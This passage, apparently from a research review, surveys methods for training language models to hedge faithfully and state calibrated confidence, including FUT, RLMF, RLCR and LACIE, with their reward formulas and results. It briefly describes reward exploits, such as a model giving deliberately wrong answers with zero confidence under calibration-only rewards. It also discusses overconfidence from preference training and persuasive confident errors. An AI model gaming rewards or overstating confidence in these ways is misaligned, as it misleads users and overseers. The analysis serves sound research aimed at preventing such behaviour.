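Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models are better than other models at stating their confidence as a number. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result from Gani and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Yoon and colleagues studied stated numbers, which researchers judge by how often the answers are right. Gani and colleagues compared the wording of the model's reasoning with its own confidence, regardless of whether the answer was right.

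Suppose a reasoning model works through a group of problems in hesitant language while its intrinsic confidence stays at 0.9. It ends each one by stating 60% confidence, and 60% of its answers are right. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the hesitant language in its reasoning is unfaithful to its intrinsic confidence.

A model's tone can also match its confidence fairly well when most of its answers are wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the distilled DeepSeek model's working had an average decisiveness of 0.68 and an average confidence of 0.71, using the estimate that includes hidden states. Its cMFG* was a fairly high 0.76, but only 6% of its answers were right, so anyone who judged the answers by the tone of the working would have been badly misled.

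The calibration error reported with Humanity's Last Exam, which is used to compare new models, is also based on the confidence numbers that models state. A model with a low error would be useful to anyone who asks for a number, but it could still write a paragraph without hedges and give the number only when asked.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues compared numbers with words by asking four models for a percentage confidence on PopQA questions and using it in place of the confidence measured from repeated answers. Without an instruction to hedge, cMFG was between 0.11 and 0.37, and they concluded that the models' numbers and words agree poorly. The scores are so low that empty confidence bins probably contributed too, since small models mostly state numbers near 100. A fairer test would ask one of the newest models for a paragraph and, separately, for a number, then check whether it hedges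 the answers to which it gives low numbers.

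## Training a model on its own variability

Asking a model for its confidence once usually gives a poorer estimate than asking several times and combining the replies. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) finds this in most of its tests, which include GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. But every extra reply takes time and money. A developer can instead sample a model's answers before training, then train it to express in a single answer how much its answers vary.

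This training can work without reference answers because it compares the model's answers only with one another. *Position* (2026) points out that teaching a model its probability of being right does require reference answers.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, developed a simple version called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, or FUT. Take the question of who directed the film *Anything Else*. (It was Woody Allen.) The method has four steps:

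1. The model answers the question ten times. Say seven answers name Allen and three name one other director.
2. A small program that detects contradictions compares each answer with the other nine. Three of the nine contradict an answer of "Allen", so its confidence is 1 − 3/9 = 0.67. Seven of the nine contradict an answer naming the other director, so its confidence is 1 − 7/9 = 0.22.
3. A table drawn from research on how people interpret hedges turns 0.67 into "likely" and 0.22 into "unlikely".
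4. The model trains on all ten hedged answers. Seven say that it is likely that Allen directed the film, and three say that it is unlikely that the other director did.

Training on all ten answers, not just the most common one, keeps the model's beliefs the same, so it should still name Allen about 70% of the time. The researchers wanted to change only how the model talks about its answers, and to leave the answers themselves to whoever originally trained it.

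They used 5,654 questions from PopQA and wrote the hedges in two ways. In the interwoven version, another language model, Mistral 12B, worked the hedge into the sentence. In the other, a template added a short sentence such as "It is likely" after the answer. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training took about two and a half hours per model on one graphics processor, so most university groups could do this.

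| cMFG on PopQA | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | FUT, hedge interwoven | FUT, hedge added after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Eikema and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for random hedging. But uninformative hedging can score up to 0.75, as shown earlier, so 0.78 is not very impressive. Other results are more convincing. The trained OLMo 2 13B used the whole range of hedges from "impossible" to "certain", and only 50 of its 932 answers scored below 0.5 for faithfulness. If hedges and confidence were unrelated and both evenly spread, about a quarter of the answers would score that low.

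The same model also improved on two other sets of factual questions, scoring 0.76 and 0.77. A different list of hedges worked just as well (0.80). Accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions. The mix of answers the model gave to a question changed little, and adding the hedge afterwards changed it less than rewording the prompt did.

The trained models got the same plain prompt as before, which didn't mention uncertainty. On short factual questions, they hedge without being asked and in a single pass, so they calibrate themselves even on the strict reading.

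Interwoven hedges did better, which is a little surprising because they usually come before the answer ("It is very likely that Woody Allen..."), whereas Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma stores its evaluation of an answer just after writing it. Eikema and colleagues suggest that interwoven hedges are easier to learn because they sound more natural. Another possible reason is that some of the added sentences are confusing. Either "It is impossible" or "It is almost impossible" followed 48% of all answers in the added-sentence version, but 72% of the least faithful ones. Naming a director and then adding "It is impossible" is close to nonsense, and the language model that scored decisiveness may not have scored it reliably.

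The interwoven version has a related problem. It called more than half of its PopQA answers impossible or almost impossible, because its answers to these questions varied so much. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to be the director. This may be faithful, but it sounds like a denial, even though Elsley was the name the model favoured. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm probably wrong" would express the same doubt and tell the reader more clearly what to check. The faithfulness score doesn't distinguish between these two wordings.

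### Answers with more than one claim

Eikema and colleagues tested only short factual questions, where at least 98% of the answers made a single claim. An explanation makes many claims, and most of them won't appear in every sample. Suppose a model writes a short biography that says its subject studied in Leiden. It then writes 20 more biographies of the same person, of which three say the same, two name another university, and 15 don't mention where he studied. It is unclear how to calculate the model's confidence in the Leiden claim from these samples.

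FUT's formula counts only contradictions, so the confidence is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes a way to build training targets for single claims, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. It leaves out samples that neither support nor contradict the claim, which gives 1 − 2/5 = 0.60. The method described in the next part counts a sample as half a contradiction if the judge gives no clear verdict. If the judge gave no clear verdict on any of the 15 biographies that don't mention the claim, the confidence would be about 0.53. In FUT's table, these three values correspond to "very likely", "likely" and "possible". Training a model to hedge faithfully in a paragraph therefore requires first deciding how to count samples that don't mention a claim.

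FUT also had mixed results when other researchers applied it to other models and tasks. Liu and colleagues trained four models with it and tested them on ten sets of questions, including mathematics and reading comprehension. Average cMFG* rose from 0.60 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.67 for Qwen3 8B, but Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.38. For the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, faithfulness in mathematics dropped from 0.50 to 0.28.

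They conclude that FUT works mainly on questions like the ones it was trained on. Their figures only partly support this, because Qwen3 8B scored 0.57 on PopQA, the set it was trained on, and over 0.70 on several others. The training may have suited this model poorly. FUT also competes with their own method, though they tested it using its published code and recommended settings.

FUT's fixed phrases can also go wrong when the model has no answer. When asked who produced the film *Compliance*, a Llama model trained with FUT replied that it was "very likely" that it didn't have enough information.

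### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

FUT shows a model examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF) to train the first step of their two-step system. In that step, the model states a numerical confidence after each sentence. A second model then turns the numbers into hedges.

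For each training question, the model writes 32 answers. The program also uses repeated answers to estimate the model's intrinsic confidence in each sentence. It then adds up several rewards, each multiplied by a weight:

| Reward | Weight | What earns a high reward | Needs a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12 | Stated confidence matches intrinsic confidence | No |
| Factual calibration | 1 | Stated confidence is high for a right answer, low for a wrong one | Yes |
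| Accuracy | 1 | The answer is right | Yes |
| Format (two rewards) | 3 each | Every sentence has a properly marked confidence | No |

With c for the confidence stated after a sentence and g for the intrinsic confidence in it, the faithfulness reward is

faithfulness reward = average over the sentences of 1 − (c − g)²

As in ordinary reinforcement learning, the training computes each answer's advantage, which is its total minus the average total for all 32 answers to the same question. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

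RLMF adds a test of self-knowledge. After each answer, a separate prompt asks the model how well the confidence it stated matches its true confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program compares this prediction with the answer's actual score, the share of sentences in which the stated and intrinsic confidence differ by less than 0.10:

Z = 1 − (predicted score − actual score)²

If an answer's faithfulness is above the group average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of the answer's advantage by k + Z, with k set to 1. It doesn't scale the other parts of the advantage, or any part for answers with below-average faithfulness.

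Suppose an answer has five sentences, and the stated confidence is close enough in four of them, so its actual score is 0.8. Suppose also that its weighted faithfulness reward is 0.2 above the group average. If the model predicted a score of 0.6, then Z = 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the scaled advantage is 0.2 × 1.96 = 0.392. If it predicted 0.1, then Z = 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and the scaled advantage is 0.2 × 1.51 = 0.302. The answer is equally faithful in both cases, but training reinforces it about 30% more when the model predicted its score more accurately.

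Because of the 1 in the multiplier, scaling never shrinks a faithful answer's advantage, even when self-judgment is poor. With k = 0, the second advantage would be 0.102, about half the original 0.2.

### Results of RLMF

The reinforcement learning used 2,000 PopQA questions. The table shows average cMFG* on all ten question sets. "Plain RL" means the same training without the multiplier.

| Model | Before | Plain RL | RLMF, numbers | RLMF, hedges | Accuracy before → after RLMF |
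|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.31 → 0.41 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.55 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.56 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.49 → 0.50 |

These are the highest faithfulness scores so far, well above those of the prompted frontier models. The models also improved on the older cMFG measure, where Llama rose from 0.52 to 0.82 and Qwen3 8B from 0.53 to 0.81. Both final scores are higher than the models could get by making every answer sound 50% likely. After training on PopQA, the models were similarly faithful at all levels of intrinsic confidence, whereas the original models did badly when their confidence was low.

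Accuracy stayed steady or improved. Llama's improvement probably came from the rewards for correct answers, because plain RL raised its accuracy almost as much, to 0.40. In an early experiment on PopQA, removing the accuracy reward lowered Llama's accuracy from 0.39 to 0.27.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the metacognitive part. Liu and colleagues report that RLMF beats plain RL by up to 63%, but that figure is for Qwen3 8B. For the other three models, the gain is 0.07, or about 9%. Plain RL left Qwen3 8B slightly less faithful than before any training, with a score of 0.20 on one set of questions. They also noticed that models trained with plain RL often wrote gibberish after failing to close a formatting tag. So the 63% may partly reflect RLMF preventing broken output, which is useful but has little to do with self-knowledge.

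The multiplier favours answers that the model judged well, but it also gives faithfulness more weight, up to double, in every above-average answer. A fair test would replace Z with a constant or shuffle its values among the answers. The researchers don't seem to have tried this, although they did try several other formulas for Z. Llama scored 0.84 with the squared difference, 0.77 with the plain difference, 0.62 with the difference raised to the power of three quarters, and 0.74 with its square root. There is no obvious reason why the third formula should be the worst, so results may vary a lot from one training run to the next. With k = 2, Llama's score dropped to 0.76 and its accuracy to 0.22.

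They also found that Z rose during training, which they take as a sign that the models got better at judging themselves. But Z could rise even if a model's self-judgment never changed. If a model always predicts a score of 0.9, Z is 0.64 when its actual score is 0.3, and rises to 1 when training raises the actual score to 0.9. The multiplier also doesn't train the model's predictions directly, because the model makes them in a separate reply that earns no reward.

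### What RLMF gets from outside

RLMF relies on outside help during training. Two of the rewards need reference answers, and another model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the sampled answers agree and whether they are correct. Because this help ends with training, it doesn't disqualify RLMF as self-calibration under the definitions given earlier.

The models also went through a preparatory stage meant to teach them the output format. The training examples came from all ten question sets, up to 200 from each, and each sentence was followed by the model's intrinsic confidence, estimated from 20 more samples. This is essentially FUT with numbers in place of hedges. For Llama, this stage alone raised cMFG* from 0.60 to 0.72, half of the total gain.

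The preparatory stage also weakens the claim that training on PopQA generalises to nine other kinds of question, since the models had already seen examples of all ten. Without that stage, Llama still averaged about 0.81, but Qwen3 8B averaged only about 0.69. The training therefore does generalise to some extent, but how much depends on the model.

In use, the trained model still needs a system prompt that asks for a confidence after each sentence and tells the model that it has "perfect privileged access" to its internal confidence. The numbers then have to be turned into words, which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did in the main experiments. It received the answer and, for each sentence, 20 hedges that people had rated as expressing about that level of confidence. Qwen3 8B did the rewriting equally well, so the second model doesn't have to be a stronger one.

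As in the MetaFaith study, Liu and colleagues had three graduate students compare answers. On 120 examples, the students preferred the rewritten answers to FUT's between 95% and 98% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the situation. This is unsurprising because FUT repeats nine stock phrases, while Gemini had a long list of hedges and instructions to write naturally. The students again judged only the wording, so the study doesn't show that the hedges would help anyone rely on the model appropriately.

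### Methods without reference answers

FUT needs no reference answers, and neither do several other methods from 2026. Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026) argue in *SAGE* that the usual measures of agreement make poor training targets. Counting how often the most common answer appears ignores how the other answers are distributed. Measuring similarity of meaning with a general-purpose program treats "52" and "53" as almost the same, even though at most one of them can be the solution to an equation.

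Their measure combines the two by multiplying the similarity in meaning of each pair of sampled answers by a factor that is lower when the final answers differ. It then computes an entropy from the table of similarities, scaled so that it is 0 when all the answers are alike and 1 when they have nothing in common. In the earlier example of ten samples split seven to three, the uncertainty would be 0.61 ÷ 2.30 = 0.27 if the two groups counted as completely different. In practice, the two groups still have some similarity, so the value would be lower.

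The model learns to state this uncertainty along with its answer. The training adjusts only that statement and takes the answer as given, so it does not directly push the model to change what it believes.

Shi and colleagues tested small Qwen2.5 models. On a set of mathematics problems, the Brier score of the 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 0.359 to 0.020. This score probably compares the model's stated uncertainty with the sampled target, which would make it a measure of faithfulness. A score based on whether the answers were right could not be this low, because 26% of the model's answers were wrong even among the half it was surest of.

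Accuracy among the half of answers in which the model is most confident is easier to interpret. It rose from 66% to 74% in mathematics and from 44% to 65% on trivia. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the gain in mathematics was smaller, from 66% to 70%. The statements therefore became more useful for picking out reliable answers, at least in small models that were initially bad at this.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* shows how easily this kind of training can fail. The plan, published in advance, was to teach Gemma 3 4B to state the agreement among ten samples. It failed because a filter had removed the low-confidence examples, leaving targets that were nearly all the same. Without the filter, the stated confidence had an AUC of 0.77 on new trivia questions, compared with 0.70 for a measure based on token probabilities. When the researchers shuffled the targets among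 the questions, the AUC fell to 0.50, so the improvement came from the content of the targets. A similar control could establish whether this is also true of RLMF. But the model learned only to sort its answers into high and low confidence, and the result comes from a single training run.

Other methods differ in whether the model itself learns to state its confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains a separate predictor on the agreement among sampled answers, and the predictor then estimates confidence from a single answer. Its calibration error was lower than that of the model's own stated confidence in every group of models and tasks, but the model isn't calibrating itself. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the model to state its uncertainty. The training target is an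 entropy converted into a probability, and the conversion normally requires some reference answers.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains the answers themselves by rewarding a combination of consistency and correctness. This changes how often the model gives each answer, and therefore its intrinsic confidence. The paper describes FUT and RLMF, by contrast, as leaving the model's answers largely unchanged. Measurements support this for FUT, but it is doubtful for RLMF, since Llama's accuracy rose by a third. A model can become more faithful either by adjusting its words to fit its confidence or by becoming more consistent until its confidence fits its words, and a faithfulness score alone doesn't show which happened.

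None of this training helps with errors the model makes every time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining their method with outside checks. If all ten samples give the same wrong dose of a drug, the training teaches the model to state that dose without hedging.

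## Training on right answers and on listeners

Reference answers can expose errors that a model repeats in every sample. But developers already train models on reference answers and people's ratings, and this training often makes the models sound more confident.

### How training makes text overconfident

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which tends to give it well-calibrated probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real text. If its high probabilities were generally too high, scaling them down would reduce the penalty, so training should remove the error. The paper also reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less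 so after reinforcement learning.

A model with well-calibrated probabilities can still hedge badly, because pretraining doesn't reward it for writing "I think" before the answers it is unsure of. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, had a second model judge trivia answers mainly by how confident they sounded. For three pretrained models, before any training on human preferences, these judgments barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.53 to 0.57).

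Preference training seems to make this worse. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two models before and after this training by asking them common-sense questions and having them rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before the training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

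To find out why, they took answers from a standard test of reward models and made two copies of each. One copy ended with a confidence score between 7 and 10, the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the test marked the answer as the worse of its pair.

This test is somewhat artificial, because training data for reward models rarely contains such scores and people don't usually hedge by writing "Confidence: 2". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who say that reward data penalises hedges in ordinary prose. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also says that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, but relies on earlier work for this.

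Leng and colleagues provide better evidence by changing the reward model. They trained it to favor high confidence scores on the better answer in each pair and low scores on the worse one. On school math problems, a Llama model trained with this reward model had an expected calibration error (ECE) 6.4 percentage points lower than after ordinary preference training, and an accuracy 2.7 points higher.

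Their second method leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what is left, and then adjusts the score:

reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and the average is a running average of recent scores. If an answer scores 0.5 above average, stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.4 to the reward and stating 0.1 subtracts 0.4. If it scores 0.5 below average, the signs reverse.

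Neither method needs reference answers. Both assume that an answer people like is probably right, so they would still reward a model for high confidence in a persuasive wrong answer.

### The grading argument

Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing errors.

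They propose a penalty based on a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure can expect −0.2 and should decline. With t = 0 there is no penalty, and any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile.

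Kalai and colleagues want the major tests to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. A single model can then adjust and do well at every threshold. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model does best depends on the penalty.

This argument explains guessing better than it explains an assured tone. A grader who accepts "C" will usually accept "probably C" too, so this kind of grading gives a model no reason either to hedge or to avoid hedging. The preference for confident prose probably comes from another source, such as the raters.

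Grading affects a model more directly when developers use it as the training reward. Reasoning models often learn from a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and then asked it for its confidence. It got 63.0% of the questions right, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that reported 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores.

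### Defending an answer already written

The other cause that Steyvers and colleagues suggested is that models tend to justify an answer after writing it. This is plausible because most of the explanations a model learned from presumably support the answers they follow.

Yona and colleagues point to studies in which reasoning at length made models hallucinate more and decline to answer less often. They describe the models as effectively "rationalizing incorrect answers", but they also say that training pushes models to finish with an answer. Much the same behaviour would follow from the grading argument.

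Damani and colleagues' experiments give some indirect evidence. After writing out its reasoning, the model gave very high probabilities to the tokens of its final answer, whether or not the answer was right. The researchers suggest that the model had already committed to the answer while reasoning. That commitment inflated its confidence, but the probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72.

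They also prompted the model to analyse its uncertainty after answering. This lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, as one would expect if it was defending its answer. In a version trained to give accurate confidence, the analysis lowered ECE from 0.09 to 0.03. If models do defend their answers, training can apparently make them do it less. A more direct test would be to show a model the same wrong answer twice, once as its own and once as a stranger's, and compare how firmly it argues for it.

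### Rewarding accurate confidence

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans started this line of work in 2022 with *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems, using its measured accuracy on each type of problem as the target. If the model got 40% of one type right, it would learn to state 40% confidence for that type. These targets can become outdated as training changes the model. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring each answer as the current model writes it.

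Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write an answer and a confidence, q. The reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q².

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

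p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term penalizes stating anything other than p. When p is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average score of 0.49, stating 1.0 gives 0.40, and stating 0.5 gives 0.45. The squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

The formula also rewards the model for giving its best answer. With accurate confidence, the expected reward is p², so an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average and one with a 10% chance earns 0.01.

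Without the reward for correctness, the model could score better by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. That would incur no penalty, while an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, given with 70% confidence, would incur an average penalty of 0.21. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration could be exploited this way.

Some proper scoring rules would still let a model earn more by answering badly on purpose. The log score, another common rule, adds the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If RLCR used it, a model that reported 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while deliberate nonsense with zero confidence would earn 0. Nonsense would earn more whenever the best answer had less than about a 65%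 chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the squared error prevents this because it can never exceed 1.

RLCR's reward can be derived from Kalai and colleagues' penalty. Suppose that a model stating a confidence of q must answer at every threshold t below q and decline at every threshold above it. Multiplying all the points at each threshold by 1 − t doesn't change when answering is better than declining, and a right answer then earns 1 − t while a wrong one loses t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one loses q²/2. Doubling these gives RLCR's rewards.

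At a single high threshold, a model that is 10% sure of an answer should say "I don't know", but under RLCR it should give its guess and say it is 10% sure. The reader can then decide whether the guess is worth checking.

### Results of RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs per question. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest. The model should therefore have been much less sure of some answers than of others.

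The table shows results on HotpotQA before the slash and on six other question sets after it. The third method trains a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Training | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.24 |
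| RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.03 / 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It also did slightly better than the second model, although that model was as large as the first. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: a model judging its own answers can use the internal representations that produced them, it reasons about its uncertainty in writing, and its confidence has to keep adapting as it improves. They tested only the written reasoning separately, and it helped.

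The improvement in discrimination is smaller. On HotpotQA, RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, while a model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% would score 0.24. Much of the gain therefore came from lowering the model's confidence to a realistic average. On the other six datasets, the ECE was still high, at 0.21. When the model answered the same question from these datasets several times, its confidences in conflicting answers often added up to more than 100%.

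In mathematics, RLCR alone had an AUC of 0.67, well below the 0.78 of the second model. It caught up when the researchers trained its model on 500 examples of DeepSeek-R1 analysing uncertainty before applying RLCR. But this extra step lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, perhaps because the model lost some of its earlier knowledge.

RLCR teaches a model to state low confidence on the kinds of questions it reliably gets wrong, even when its answers are consistent. This confidence may be unfaithful in the sense used here, because it depends on how often the model is right about such questions, not on how much its answers agree.

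RLMF rewards both kinds of match, because Liu and colleagues expected that training for faithfulness alone might make the model less well calibrated.

RLCR scores only the final answer and the model's numerical confidence. The model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before giving that number, so training can influence the analysis indirectly. But a model could still earn the full reward if it wrote a confidently worded explanation and then gave its confidence as 40%.

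### Rewarding what a reader comes to believe

Researchers can also train a model on how its text affects a reader. In LACIE, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had a speaker model, Mistral-7B, write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second language model, the listener, estimated how likely it was to accept each answer, and the researchers counted an estimate above the median, 0.66, as acceptance.

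They then ranked the possible outcomes:

- The best outcomes are a right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects.
- A right answer that the listener rejects is worse.
- A wrong answer that the listener accepts is the worst.

The speaker trained on pairs of answers to the same question and learned to favour the one with the better outcome. This training can change anything in the text that affects the listener, including tone and level of detail.

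One question was which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from Coolio's song "Gangsta's Paradise". The answer is *Dangerous Minds*. Before training, the model confidently named the wrong film. Afterwards, it guessed a Batman film and said it wasn't too sure.

LACIE raised the AUC of the listener's judgments from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral-7B and from 0.53 to 0.80 for Llama3-70B. Its AUC was on average 13 points higher than that of the same models trained only to prefer right answers, so including the listener in training helped. But Mistral trained with LACIE declined to answer 25% of the questions, up from less than 1%.

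Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, applied the idea to whole paragraphs. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables a reader to make calibrated predictions about related questions. Their training of Llama 2 7B had two stages:

1. The model writes many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model summarises them in one paragraph that expresses more confidence in claims that appear more often, and Llama trains on these summaries.
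2. Llama writes a new paragraph on the topic of a trivia question. A simulated reader uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and Llama's reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right one.

If the reader gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the reward is −0.11. If the reader gives it 0.05, the reward is −3.00, so the reward heavily penalizes text that confidently misleads the reader.

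The same log score could be exploited in RLCR, where the model gives the answer whose correctness it has to predict. It could give an answer that is certain to be wrong and score well by predicting that. Here the question and its right answer are fixed in advance, so Band and colleagues' model can raise its reward only by leading the reader to give the right answer a higher probability.

Their trained model wrote paragraphs that expressed different levels of confidence in different claims. In a biography of the Formula 1 designer Rory Byrne, it stated 75% confidence that he had worked for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is from South Africa, so a reader who trusted the hedge would have considered only two wrong answers.

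Readers of the trained model's paragraphs were much better calibrated than readers of paragraphs from a version trained only to be factual, and they were at least as accurate. The improvement also appeared on science and biomedical questions, although only simulated readers judged those. In biographies, individual claims were better calibrated and more accurate, but Band and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose partly because the model made vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

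### Whose knowledge the listener has

Both groups tried to keep the listener's own knowledge out of its judgments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues instructed their listener to ignore what it knew, but this did not work reliably, so they also deleted the answer from the text before the listener saw it. The listener could then base its judgment on the tone and the supporting details, but not on how plausible the answer was. Band and colleagues' simulated reader took both the possible answers and their probabilities from the paragraph.

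This is a reasonable model of someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject, and it keeps the listener from rewarding answers just because it agrees with them. But it trains the speaker for a reader who can't check the reasons. A doctor reading about a diagnosis might learn more from the one symptom that doesn't fit than from a stated confidence of 60%. Training with a listener that knows no medicine does little to encourage the speaker to mention that symptom, unless it changes how likely the diagnosis sounds.

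Band and colleagues define calibration relative to a particular reader, so a developer could simulate an expert reader instead. The best text might then be quite different, because it would be rewarded only for improving on what the expert already knew.

Training on a listener can also make a model more persuasive. After LACIE training, Mistral's right answers were more detailed and sometimes sounded more authoritative. It justified one correct answer about Pearl Harbor with "Duh." Training penalizes this style when the model's answer is wrong according to the reference answer. In ordinary use there is no reference answer, so the model's most confident errors may be more convincing than before training.

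### Whether the gains held with human readers

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues recruited five people through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to accept or reject the model's answers to 100 trivia questions. The researchers presented the answers as coming from a teammate in a game. They left out the 21 or 22 questions whose answers participants already knew.

People accepted 32 of the original model's 42 wrong answers, but only 17 of the trained model's 41. They accepted 31 of 37 right answers before training and 30 of 37 after it. The AUC, calculated with the method described earlier for yes-or-no judgments, rises from 0.54 to 0.70. That is a large improvement for a change in wording, but only five people took part. Some of the improvement may also come from replies in which the trained model said it didn't know, which anyone can reject.

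Band and colleagues also found that the gains on trivia questions held with human readers, whose predictions closely matched those of the simulated readers. This match is less surprising because the model stated much of its confidence as percentages, which a person and a program can copy equally easily. Band and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether people and models interpret vaguer phrases the same way.

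Like the simulated readers, the human readers were meant to rely on the text rather than on what they already knew. Band and colleagues told them to ignore any prior knowledge of the answer, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded questions that the readers could already answer. These studies show that the training can help people who depend on the text, but they don't test whether it helps people who could have judged the answer for themselves.

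## How readers use hedges, numbers and reasons

Suppose a model writes, "I'm not certain, but the carts have the same velocity, because they stick together when they collide." The hedge expresses the model's confidence, and its value to a reader depends on how well the model judges whether it is right. The reason is evidence about the answer itself, and a reader who knows some mechanics can check it regardless of who wrote it.

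A reader who knows no mechanics can still use the hedge if it matches the model's confidence and that confidence is a decent guide to whether the model is right. The rationale helps her little, because she can't tell a good one from a bad one.

### What testimony and evidence are worth

Bayes' rule puts this in numbers. When a reader notices some feature of an explanation, her odds that the answer is right should change as follows:

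odds after = odds before × (share of right answers with the feature ÷ share of wrong answers with it)

Suppose a reader expects 75% of a model's physics answers to be right, which is odds of 3 to 1. The model writes "I'm not sure" with 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A hedge therefore divides her odds by three, and she should give the answer a 50% chance of being right. Without a hedge, her odds double to 6 to 1, or about 86%. She needs a rough idea of how often the model hedges on right and wrong answers, but she doesn't need to know any physics.

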